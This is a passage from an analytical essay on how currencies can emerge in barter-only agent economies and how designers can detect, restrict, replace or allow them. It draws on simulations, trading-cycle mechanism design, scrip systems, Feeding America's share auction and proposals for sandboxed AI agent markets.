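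After two simulated weeks, about as long as most such studies last, the agents' wealth ranking had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.964 between starting and final rank. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.752. The ranking that looked fixed after two weeks was changing slowly, and a convention about money could form just as slowly.

Agents have also reportedly moved in the opposite direction, from money to barter. Enterprise DNA's *An agent-only RuneScape server is producing real emergent economics* describes a version of the online game played entirely by AI agents. They supposedly found ways to produce coins faster than the game removed them, the coins lost value, and barter began to replace cash. This is plausible, since human players of similar games have also turned to other goods when the official coin worked badly. But the article is a short second-hand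 item from a consultancy and gives no prices or trade records. It also omits the most interesting detail, which is what the agents traded instead of coins, because a single item that kept turning up in their trades would have been a new currency.

In several of these experiments, the choice of model made a large difference. In Project Deal, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $3.64 more on average than those running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic re-ran each book market dozens of times and found that the model affected agents' negotiation results more than their instructions did. In Pokhara, replacing the model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, but deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect.

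Instructions can still affect conventions, as opposed to haggling. Baronchelli cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which harmless-looking changes to the wording of pricing agents' instructions altered how far the agents raised prices above the competitive level. An agent told to get its good as fast as possible might well refuse the cloth that an agent told to help the market run smoothly would accept. Rohit and Imas's result is therefore specific to the models and prompts they used, and a barter-only system that developed no currency with one model could develop one after a model upgrade.

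## How to test a barter-only system for a hidden currency

A model upgrade, a longer run or a new message channel could produce a currency in a market that had none before, so designers need a repeatable test. Most of the test can be done with trade records. These should show the time, agents, goods and amounts for every swap. They should also include refused offers, gifts, production, consumption and messages.

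The designer also needs a list of the goods each agent can use. This comes from the reward function in a simulation and from the instructions given to language-model agents. The list should cover the whole run, because an agent may accept salt today to use tomorrow.

Identical units are hard to follow from hand to hand, because an agent that receives one may keep it and trade away one it already had. But if an agent starts with no salt and can neither make nor use it, any salt it trades away must have come from someone else. The most useful measures therefore concern these agents.

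### A worked example

The log below is an invented example from a market with 100 agents and ten goods. Salt is the suspected currency, and 25 agents can use it, while 60 can use honey, which is merely popular. No swap includes more than one unit of either.

| Measure | Salt | Honey |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps in which an agent received it | 240 | 240 |
| Received by agents with no use for it | 180 (75%) | 12 (5%) |
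| Units those agents traded on | 162 (90%) | 3 (25%) |
| Average number of swaps per unit | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Other goods it traded against | 9 | 8 |
| Share of price quotes stated in it | 62% | 3% |

The first percentage is 180/240. Three quarters of the agents have no use for salt, and they received three quarters of it, so they seem to accept it about as readily as the agents that can use it. This would happen if salt were a currency, but also if agents accepted any good. Yasutomi (1998), in *Money and Time*, simulated 50 people who each made a different good, and found that no money appeared when they would take almost anything, since nobody then had trouble trading. The honey column rules out this second explanation, because agents with no use for honey are 40% of the market but received only 5% of the honey.

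The search model uses the chance that an agent accepts an offer, which differs from a share of receipts. Suppose the agents with no use for salt accepted 180 offers of it and turned down 120. Their acceptance rate is then 180 out of 300, or 60%. To calculate this rate, a designer has to record refused offers as well as completed swaps.

The second percentage, 162/180, shows that agents didn't just collect salt. They may have received some of the remaining 18 units too late to spend them, so it is best to leave out units received near the end of a run.

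Dividing the number of swaps by the number of units that makers sold gives the average number of times each unit was swapped. For salt, 240 swaps minus 162 resales leaves 78 units sold by their makers, so each was swapped about 3.1 times, assuming that agents who can use salt consume what they receive. For honey, the average is 240/237, or about 1.01, so nearly every unit went straight from its maker to someone who ate it.

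The number of goods that salt trades against is weak evidence by itself that salt is a currency, since a popular good like honey will also trade against most things. What the other goods trade against is better evidence. In the single-good design that Dubey and colleagues describe, every other good trades only against the money. If agents picked pairs of goods at random, a given good would take part in 2/n of all swaps, where n is the number of goods. That is 20% with ten goods but 67% with three, so in a market with few goods, even a very high share may be weak evidence of a currency.

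The last row covers offers and messages that state what a good is worth, such as "two salt for the bread". These can reveal a unit of account that seldom changes hands, like the beaver skins at Fort Yukon.

### How widely and for how long

Researchers who simulate the origin of money have to decide when a good counts as money. *Multiscaling edge effects in an agent-based money emergence model* (Oświęcimka, Drożdż and colleagues, 2013) uses a later version of Yasutomi's model. Each of 50 agents makes one good and needs another, chosen at random. Every agent keeps a score for each good. When two agents meet, each raises its score for the goods it failed to get last time, and then both adopt the average of their scores. An agent asks for any good with a score above a fixed threshold, even one it doesn't need.

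In this model, a good counts as money if it has the highest average score, some trade takes place, agents exchange the good relatively often, and it keeps the top score for long enough. The condition about trade matters because agents update their scores even when they meet without trading, so a good could become everyone's favourite without anyone trading anything. Similarly, the language-model agents agreed that IOUs would make good money but never used them as money.

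The time condition matters too. When the threshold was 1, the leading good changed constantly. At 2.5, one good could lead for as long as 35,000 turns of 50 meetings each. In *Competition of Commodities for the Status of Money in an Agent–based Model*, Gębarowski, Drożdż and colleagues (2014) found that two goods often took turns in the lead. Averaged over the whole run, such a pair will look like two fairly popular goods, although each was the leading currency for part of the time. The measures should therefore cover successive stretches of a run as well as the whole.

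Howitt and Clower use a much stricter test in *The Emergence of Economic Organization*. In their simulation, 2,160 people trade ten goods through shops, each of which deals in only two of them. Many people have to sell their own good for a third one at one shop, then trade that for the good they want at another. Anyone who makes or wants the currency can trade directly, so at most 2,160 × 8/10 = 1,728 people can need it as a go-between. They count a good as money if the number of people using it this way stays within 1% of that maximum for ten years in a row.

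When shops cost nothing to run, fewer than 3% of the fully developed markets passed. In the ones that failed, the number of people trading indirectly still averaged 77% of the maximum, but the most common go-between good reached only 39%. Under a yes-or-no test, these markets would count as having no currency, although most people were accepting goods they didn't want. Reporting the share for each good is better because it shows how close the market is to having one currency.

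### False alarms

The designer should count how many different agents accepted salt without having a use for it, and map where it went, because resale between regions can look like the use of money. Fruit Market's merchants resold apples this way, and the apples moved in one direction and through few agents. If salt were only passing through merchants, a typical unit would change hands twice, and a handful of agents would account for most of the 180 receipts.

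Stockpiling can be hard to distinguish from using a good as money. An agent that expects a shortage may buy more salt than it needs and later sell the surplus, without treating salt as money. But an agent that can use a good may also accept extra units as money. Samanidou, Zschischang and colleagues, in *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, describe a model by Donangelo and Sneppen in which traders sometimes take a good they already have, with a probability that depends on how often others have recently asked for it. To distinguish stockpiling from use as money, the designer can check whether agents buy extra salt after its supply falls or after other agents start asking for it.

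The main count should exclude gifts, because an agent may accept a useless object if it can do so without giving anything in return. Gifts should still be listed separately, since a series of them may be credit.

Uneven holdings can also lead most agents to trade the same good. Vázquez (2009) simulated 100 agents trading three goods, all of which they valued, in *Scale Invariance, Bounded Rationality and Non-Equilibrium Economics*. Each pair made whichever swap benefited them most. For about 60 steps, more than 95% of agents traded one particular good, k, compared with the 67% expected from random choice. Vázquez calls this a monetary phase and argues that it arose because agents' holdings of k varied most, so swapping k usually brought the largest gain.

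These agents consider only the benefit of the current swap, not whether someone else will later accept k, so k is not a medium of exchange by the definition used here. Vázquez also produced the pattern artificially by randomly changing how much k each agent held, after which about 90% of agents traded it. A designer who finds one good in nearly every swap should therefore check how unevenly agents hold it before concluding that it is money.

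### What a goods log misses

Ferraciolli and Araújo complain that most researchers who simulate money look for a single commodity that becomes a medium of exchange, and neglect credit, units of account and currencies that exist side by side. Measures borrowed from those simulations don't detect these other forms of money either.

IOUs are the most serious hidden currency to check for among language-model agents. If B gives A goods for a promise of apples, then uses that promise to buy goods from C, a log of goods will show only transfers that look like gifts. For each transfer that brought nothing in return, the designer can search earlier messages for a promise. If C collects the apples without ever having dealt with A, the promise has circulated. Searching for "owe" will miss a promise such as "the next basket is yours", so someone should also read a sample of the messages.

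Agents may exchange favours without writing down any promises. In that case, the designer can calculate what each agent has given and received without payment, and check whether agents that have given little relative to what they received get less help. If so, the agents are probably keeping accounts, even if only in memory.

An average over all agents can hide a currency that only one group uses. Suppose ten of 100 agents accept salt nine times out of ten, and the others always refuse it. If everyone receives the same number of offers, the overall acceptance rate is 9%. The designer should group agents by whom they trade with and repeat the measures within each group. Some of Howitt and Clower's markets had two or more go-between goods for a long time, and none of those goods came close to general use.

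A small group's currency can still matter to the rest of the market. When Howitt and Clower joined two economies that used different goods as money, the combined economy was very likely to settle on one.

### Changing the system to see what happens

Records alone are often consistent with several explanations. If the designer can copy the system and change one thing at a time, the effects of each change can help narrow down the explanations.

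One test is to remove salt and count how many agents still obtain the other goods they want. The total number of swaps is a poor measure because removing salt eliminates its 240 swaps whether or not it is a currency. Removing honey would affect the agents that want honey but should have little effect on agents trying to exchange bread for cloth. If salt is the currency, removing it should make that exchange harder.

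The experiment measures how much reinforcement learning agents currently depend on salt. If the agents can keep learning during the experiment, it also shows whether they adopt a replacement, as prisoners did after tobacco bans. The checklist from prisons and games suggests which goods to watch.

A gentler change leaves salt in the market but makes it useless to everyone. If agents continue to accept and spend it, it has become token money. If they stop, it may still have been a commodity money, because in the circle of As, Bs and Cs, an A can spend cloth only because Bs want it. Agents may also refuse useless salt simply because they know when the run ends.

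If no currency appears, the designer can find out whether agents are unable to use one or only unable to start one. Yasutomi's simulation shows the difference. Its participants accept a good they don't need if at least X of the 50 demand it.

| People who must demand the good (X) | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | People take almost anything, and no money appears |
| 2 to about 12 | A currency can appear without help |
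| 13 to 20 | People can't create a currency but will keep one introduced from outside |
| More than 20 | Even a currency introduced from outside collapses |

At X = 21, Yasutomi started with one good that everyone demanded, but it had lost that status after about 50 steps. An ordinary test would find no currency at either X = 15 or X = 21, but the market at X = 15 is much more likely to develop one if disturbed.

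Yasutomi's intervention was stronger than most designers will need. They can instead add a few agents that always accept salt, increase their number from run to run, and then remove them to see whether the other agents still accept it. If the threshold is 10%, as in the search model's example, adding five such agents to a market of 100 might have no effect, while adding 15 might start a currency.

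A separate test should vary the horizon, meaning both the length of the run and, for learning agents, the discount factor. In a run that Yasutomi shows, demand for one good took off only after 400 to 500 steps, so anyone who stopped at 300 would have seen ordinary barter. Howitt and Clower ran their markets for up to 400 simulated years. Trading patterns often showed no trend for decades before one good took over within a few years, so the lack of a trend is a poor reason to stop a run early.

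It is hard to say how long a test should run. Gębarowski and colleagues ran their model for a million turns and fitted a formula to how long each good stayed in the lead. At a threshold of 2.5, the probability of a lead lasting τ turns is proportional to τ^−1.06. By this formula, leads of 10,000 to 100,000 turns are almost as common as leads of 1,000 to 10,000. In *Modelling Emergence of Money*, Górski, Drożdż and Oświęcimka similarly found that one good could replace another as money, but they saw this only in sufficiently long runs.

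Messages and identities are best tested together, in four versions of the system: with both, with neither, and with each alone. If trade goes well only when agents can recognise one another, they are probably relying on favours or reputation, and salt may become more important when identities are removed. If salt becomes money only when agents can send messages, they probably agree on it in conversation. If salt becomes money without messages, they must be learning from offers and trades. In markets with public listings, the versions without messages should also exclude free text from the listings.

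All of these tests need many runs with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulation's chance events), because the same rules can support several currencies or none. Howitt and Clower made 500 runs at each of 12 levels of shop costs. In about 17% of the runs that produced a currency, the currency wasn't the good that was cheapest to trade. When they made another good more plentiful and more widely wanted, its chance of becoming the currency rose from 14% to 60%.

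The designer should identify the leading good in each run before averaging across runs. If salt becomes money in half the runs and honey in the other half, averaging each good's scores first would give both mediocre results and hide the fact that every run had a currency.

### What a null result shows

If 20 independent runs produce no currency, the true chance of a currency emerging could still be 14% per run, because at that rate about one in 20 such tests would produce none. After 500 runs without a currency, the corresponding chance is about 0.6% per run. These limits apply only to the agents, goods, rules and run length tested.

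A null result is also weak evidence about whether a currency would help the agents. They may have failed to discover something that would benefit them, as many of the people and programs that played As did.

The designer can check whether the test works by adding scripted agents that use salt as money and seeing whether the measures detect them. The check should also include a group that uses a private currency and some agents that pass IOUs to one another in messages. If the test misses these, its failure to find a currency among the learning agents is very weak evidence that they have none.

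Results from weaker agents may not carry over to stronger ones. Stronger agents may be better at starting a currency, or may need one less if they are better at barter. Even a small change in behaviour can determine whether a currency starts. In Yasutomi's model, agents that require 15 others to demand a good never start a currency, but agents that require ten can.

Short runs can also mislead, because they may end before a currency appears or while a temporary one is still in use. In Vázquez's first simulation, k's dominance ended after about 70 steps, with no visible change in exchange rates. When Yasutomi let people adjust their own thresholds, currencies repeatedly appeared and collapsed, but Howitt and Clower found that a currency was almost always permanent once established. A designer should repeat the test whenever the agents, the list of goods or the length of a run changes, and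 keep monitoring the market after it goes into use.

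## How to choose between restricting, replacing and allowing a currency

Whether a currency that appears in a barter-only system is a problem depends on why the designer left money out. If it was only to keep a simulation simple, agents that start paying one another in salt do no harm and are probably better off. If it was to measure how well agents barter, the currency spoils the measurement but doesn't hurt anyone.

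Other designers want to stop payment from deciding who gets what. In *Allocations without Money*, Kesselheim (2019) explains that payments may be left out because charging people is infeasible or unethical. Kidney exchange is an example of the ethical reason, and a currency that could buy a better place in a swap would defeat the purpose of banning payment. Leaving out payments can also let a designer arrange swaps so that no participant gains by lying about what they want, but even a small side payment can undo this.

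### A market that clears without money

Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that self-interested participants bring about the result the designer wants. Payments make this easier, because people who exaggerate how much they want something may have to pay for it. For swaps without payments, the standard method is top trading cycles, which Roth (2017), in *Truthful, Pareto Optimal Exchange Without Money*, attributes to David Gale. Each trader brings one item and gives a clearinghouse a ranking of all the items. The clearinghouse then repeats three steps until nobody is left:

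1. Each trader points to the owner of their favourite remaining item. Traders who like their own item best point to themselves.
2. The clearinghouse finds every closed circle of traders pointing to one another.
3. Everyone in a circle receives the item they pointed to and leaves with it.

In the original example, A wants bread and points to B, B wants cloth and points to C, and C wants apples and points to A. The three form a circle, so they all get what they want in the first round. A currency would add nothing, because nobody has to hold a good they don't want.

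*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that there is always at least one circle. If you start with any trader and follow the pointers, you eventually reach someone you have already visited, because the number of traders is finite. At least one trader therefore leaves in every round, so 100 traders need at most 100 rounds.

In *Top Trading Cycles*, Singh lists the properties a designer would want from such an exchange, and this method has all of them. Nobody ends up with an item they like less than the one they brought. No other allocation would help one trader without hurting another, and no group could do better by trading only among themselves. Reporting preferences honestly is also every trader's best strategy. Suppose you leave in round three. Nothing you reported could have broken up the circles that traded in the first two rounds, because you weren't part of them, and you get your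 favourite of the items that remain.

*Balanced House Allocation* (2021) describes the method as group strategy-proof, which means that no group can coordinate false rankings so that some members gain and none lose. This guarantee assumes members can't pay one another.

### How a side payment breaks the guarantee

Suppose three traders put the following values on three items.

| Trader | Owns | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
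|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | b | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | c | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone is honest, trader 1 points to trader 2, and traders 2 and 3 both point to trader 1. Traders 1 and 2 swap a and b, and each gains 10. Trader 3 is left with c, which is worth nothing to them.

If trader 3 pays trader 1 five units to rank c first, traders 1 and 3 point to each other and swap a and c. Trader 1 ends up with 9 + 5 = 14 instead of 10, and trader 3 with 100 − 5 = 95 instead of 0. Trader 2, who told the truth, keeps b and loses 10. Without the payment, trader 1 would have lost 1 by lying, so any payment between 1 and 100 makes the lie profitable for both.

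The bribe also raises the total value of the allocation from 20 to 109. Top trading cycles uses only rankings, so agent 3's gain of 100 from item a counts for no more than agent 2's gain of 10. Ignoring the size of gains is right for kidneys, but a designer allocating spare hours on a server might well prefer to give them to whoever values them most.

An open sale would do even better than the bribe. After the honest swap, agent 3 could buy item a from agent 2 for 50, which would raise the total to 110 and leave nobody worse off. But if agent 1 expects such a sale, then even without a secret deal it does better to lie and rank item a first, keep it and sell it to agent 3 directly.

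In a pure barter system, agent 3 can bribe agent 1 only by offering something agent 1 wants. This double coincidence problem protects agent 2. Once agents accept salt as money, agent 3 can pay in salt. An emergent currency therefore makes bribes easier, just as it makes trade easier.

A better clearing rule would not solve this. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, calls a rule bribe-proof if no participant can gain by lying and none can pay another to lie so that both gain. Schummer proved that when a rule has a finite number of possible outcomes and valuations can vary continuously, it can be bribe-proof only if it always gives every participant their favourite among all the outcomes it can produce.

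For swaps, this is close to an impossibility result, although Schummer doesn't state it explicitly. Suppose a bribe-proof rule never leaves anyone worse off and sometimes gives agent 1 the item that agent 2 brought. When that item is both agents' favourite, Schummer's result requires the rule to give it to agent 1, but agent 2 would be worse off without it. They can't both have it, so a bribe-proof rule that never leaves anyone worse off can't allow any swaps.

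Schummer assumes that the two traders know each other's valuations and trust each other, and describes this as the planner's worst case. The result still holds if part of the bribe is lost. Bribery is harder when traders don't know each other's valuations. Trader 1 might secretly prefer c and take the five units for a ranking 1 would have given anyway, so trader 3 has to be wary of paying. Schummer cites Crémer's finding that some rules for choosing between two outcomes withstand bribery between any two participants who lack this knowledge. But *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price*, which studies bribes among bidders in auctions, concludes that no efficient and truthful auction can resist very simple bribes, even when bidders don't know each other's valuations.

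Software agents may come fairly close to the worst case. They can tell each other what they want, and agent 3 can easily check that agent 1 kept the bargain, because 3 receives a only if 1 ranked c above b. If the system offers atomic swaps, they may not even need to trust each other. A designer who relies on honest rankings therefore cannot expect the clearing rule to prevent payments and has to keep them out some other way.

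### Making a currency harder to use

Banning the object is the easiest response. But a ban takes the object away from the agents that use it, such as the 25 who could use salt in the earlier example, and the rest will probably switch to the next most suitable good, as prisoners did. A ban makes more sense when one object does a particular harm, for instance because it is the only one that people can sell outside the system.

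Making every good perish may not stop agents from using a currency. In the earlier calculation for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, giving every good a 50% chance of spoiling at each step lowers the value of the medium of exchange from 0.71 to 0.31. It also lowers the value of the agent's own product from 0.17 to 0.04, because direct barter takes much longer. Switching to the medium still gains 0.12, which is more than the handling cost of 0.05. If only the medium spoils, switching loses about 0.01 even before the handling cost. Spoilage therefore has to target the suspected currency, and agents can respond by using something else, as they would under a ban.

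Barring resale stops indirect exchange if the designer can trace the units, for example by tying each one to the account that received it. But A, B and C can then no longer trade in pairs, so the designer also has to provide a clearinghouse. Agents can still trade promises.

A limit on holdings won't prevent a currency from emerging. In the search model, goods circulated as money even though each trader could store only one unit. A limit does stop agents from accumulating large fortunes, and it caps the size of bribes, though in the example any bribe over 1 was enough. It also blocks useful trades, because an agent at its limit has no reason to sell anything more.

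Removing messages or repeat meetings works against IOUs and favours, but it can make a commodity money more attractive. It is therefore a reasonable response to hidden debts or collusion, but a poor one to agents using salt as money. Agents may also coordinate without messages, as the sellers did when they matched prices through a public listings board.

### Removing the need for a currency

A clearinghouse removes the reason for indirect exchange, so it should be more durable than any of these restrictions. But it has to collect everyone's wants and wait until there are enough traders to match, and top trading cycles handles only one item per trader. With many goods and quantities, someone has to keep accounts. Dubey and colleagues point out that netting, which lets a trader go from one good to another in a single step, saves less than it seems because a central body may have to work out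 what everyone owes and is owed.

A central system can also fail because participants' needs differ in ways it doesn't record. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 210 regional food banks in the United States, found this when it allocated food by queue. According to *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017), a food bank that reached the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and lost its place either way. The queue shared out food fairly by weight, but Feeding America supplied only a quarter of what the food banks received and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

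Selling the food would have revealed what each food bank needed, but those in richer areas could have outbid the others. In 2005, Feeding America introduced a currency called shares, which food banks can use only to bid for food and cannot exchange for dollars. Food banks with more poor people in their area get more shares. Each day they submit sealed bids for about 50 truckloads, and at midnight the system redistributes the spent shares according to need. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total need gets 200, however much it bought.

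The bids revealed needs that the queue had missed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Altmann's *Choice by Design* estimates that the new system raised welfare as much as a 32.7% increase in food would have, and that on average 87.9% of food banks were better off. About 36% of the gain came from letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time. A designer can offer goods in batches without a currency, but Altmann measured this effect in auctions, so it might be smaller without bids.

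Some of the rules help keep the system fair. Smaller food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly, and a food bank stops receiving shares once it has 200,000. Food banks can also bid a negative amount for an unpopular load, and so earn shares by taking it. One member of the design committee told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He later became one of the system's keenest users. The system was still running twenty years later, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025), though food remained scarce.

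Prendergast attributes the success partly to two unusual conditions. So much food arrives every day that a food bank can save its shares and expect to find something it wants soon, and there is no final round. Agents in a short simulation have neither advantage.

### How an official token can fail

Computer scientists call an artificial currency of this kind scrip. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) retells the usual cautionary tale, about a babysitting co-op on Capitol Hill in Washington. Each coupon paid for half an hour of babysitting. When many couples wanted to save coupons for later, they went out less, so nobody could earn any. The co-op issued more coupons and couples started going out again, but it eventually issued so many that couples felt rich and stopped babysitting.

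In Kash and colleagues' model, an agent that needs a service pays one token to another agent chosen at random from those willing to provide it. Agents work only while they hold fewer than a certain number of tokens. Suppose all agents are alike and stop working at four tokens. With an average of two tokens each, holdings spread evenly from zero to four, so 20% of agents have none and can't pay. With an average of three, only about 5% have none. With an average of four, every agent has reached the limit, so nobody works.

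The real crash comes sooner, because agents settle for fewer tokens when tokens are easy to earn. It can also be sudden. In one of Kash and colleagues' examples, the system worked well with 10.25 tokens per agent and stopped completely at 10.5. The best supply is just below the level at which the system fails, but a sensible designer would leave a safety margin. Prices are fixed in this model. If they could move, Kash and colleagues would expect inflation instead of a crash, along with risks such as speculation.

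Several kinds of behaviour shift the crash point. When a fifth of the agents each opened one extra account, which raised their chances of getting work, the system crashed at 9.5 tokens per agent. Agents that work for free have a similar effect. If there are 1,145 of them and each can meet 1% of requests, the chance that none can help is about 1 in 100,000, so nobody else has reason to earn tokens. Language-model agents trained to be helpful might have this effect by accident.

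Hoarders, by contrast, take tokens out of circulation, and the designer can compensate by issuing more. Language-model agents may well hoard, since those in the simulated Nepalese town kept almost all of a cash grant. Regmi and colleagues also found that money piled up in businesses. When they raised the arrival rate of tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.62 times, but wages hardly changed. Issuing more tokens would not fix this buildup, but Feeding America's nightly redistribution probably would, because it returns spent shares to those who need them.

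*Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) recommends keeping the number of tokens per agent constant as a system grows. Kash and colleagues suggest that newcomers start with no tokens, so that nobody gains by leaving and rejoining, and that the designer lower prices as the number of agents rises.

Agents may still choose not to use the official token. Prisoners in Radford's camp used cigarettes instead of German marks, and *Diablo II* players used rings instead of gold, because the official money bought too little that they wanted. Agents are most likely to use an official token if it can buy everything in the market and isn't too easy to get.

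### Sealed and open agent economies

In some systems, the currency matters because the system is connected to the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and the more permeable it is, the more it and the human economy affect each other. They expect that, without intervention, a large and very permeable one will emerge by accident.

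Their main worry is contagion, in which trouble in an agent market spreads to the human economy. Automated trading is thought to have caused the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and agents that trade faster than people can react might cause something similar. They suggest, among other things, giving agents their own currency, with controls and some human oversight where it is exchanged for ordinary money. They do not want to seal the agent market off completely, because agents that could affect nothing outside it would be useless. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a follow-up by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), proposes keeping agent markets apart from the open internet and real-world finance, and having people check what agents produce before it affects outside systems.

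These controls apply to the official currency. Suppose agents start paying one another in computing credits instead, which have a price outside the sandbox, as prison stamps did outside prison. A small job costs one credit, and a credit sells for $2 outside. If the outside price rises to $4, agents will either do more work for each credit or sell their credits outside and leave the market short of money. Either way, an outside shock has entered the sandbox without anyone exchanging the official currency. A panic inside could also spread outside if agents rushed to sell their credits and held enough of them to move the outside price.

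Owners can sell a good for outside money even if it has no use outside the market. One owner can pay another $50, and the second owner's agent can then give the first owner's agent some salt for nothing. Jagex limited lopsided trades in *RuneScape* to stop this kind of deal. Owners could do the same with any transferable good, but a currency makes it much simpler because it will buy whatever the agent needs. To keep the market sealed off from outside money, a designer therefore has to watch for gifts and unbalanced swaps as well as control the official exchange.

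A leak would also undermine another proposal from Tomašev and colleagues, to give every user's agent the same budget and let the agents bid for shared resources. A user who could buy salt with dollars would have a larger budget than everyone else. Equal budgets also reward people who open several accounts. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues would require proof that each account belongs to a different person. Kash and colleagues' rule that newcomers start with nothing also avoids the problem, but it gives up the equal start.

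### Whether to allow a visible currency

The strongest reason to allow a currency is that agents may need one, and a ban may only lead them to use one that is harder to see. When Washington State's prisons banned tobacco, debt reportedly took its place. In a software market, salt in a trade log is much easier to monitor than promises scattered through thousands of messages. A visible currency can also make an economy easier to understand. Regmi and colleagues checked the total amount of money at all 41,328 recorded steps of their simulations and found that it always balanced, which let them tell where money had stopped moving.

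The case against a visible currency is strongest when the rule protects honest rankings or equal access, because a visible currency can pay for bribes and extra goods as well as a hidden one can. The currency may also be hard to remove later. If it is a commodity, like salt in the earlier example, the 25 agents that needed salt would have to compete for it with 75 that only wanted to spend it, while the agents that made salt would profit from everyone else's need for money.

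An official token avoids that last problem, since nobody has another use for it, and the designer controls its supply. If agents would clearly benefit from a currency and payment itself does no harm, I think supplying one is usually better than waiting to see which good they choose. It takes more work, though, which may not be worthwhile for a simulation that runs for an afternoon.

| Purpose of the barter-only rule | Does a currency defeat it? | Response to try first | Main cost | How it could fail |
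|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a simulation simple | No | Allow the currency and record it | The results describe an economy with money | The currency changes or collapses during a run |
| Measure how well agents barter | Yes | Bar resale, or report runs with a currency separately | Fewer trades take place | Agents trade promises instead |
| Keep payment out of the allocation | Yes | Run a clearinghouse for goods that recipients can't pass on | Everyone has to report what they want | Participants pay bribes outside the system |
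| Give poorer participants fair access | Yes, if richer ones can get more of it | Supply a token, with budgets based on need | Someone has to manage the supply | Hoarding, a crash or private sales of tokens |
| Separate agents from the human economy | Yes, if it has a price outside | Supply a token with controlled exchange, and ban goods that sell outside | Useful dealings with the outside become slower | Owners pay each other and their agents make gifts |
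| Prevent debt or collusion | Not by itself | Restrict promises and private messages, and tolerate a commodity money | Agents lose the benefits of credit | Agents coordinate through public listings |
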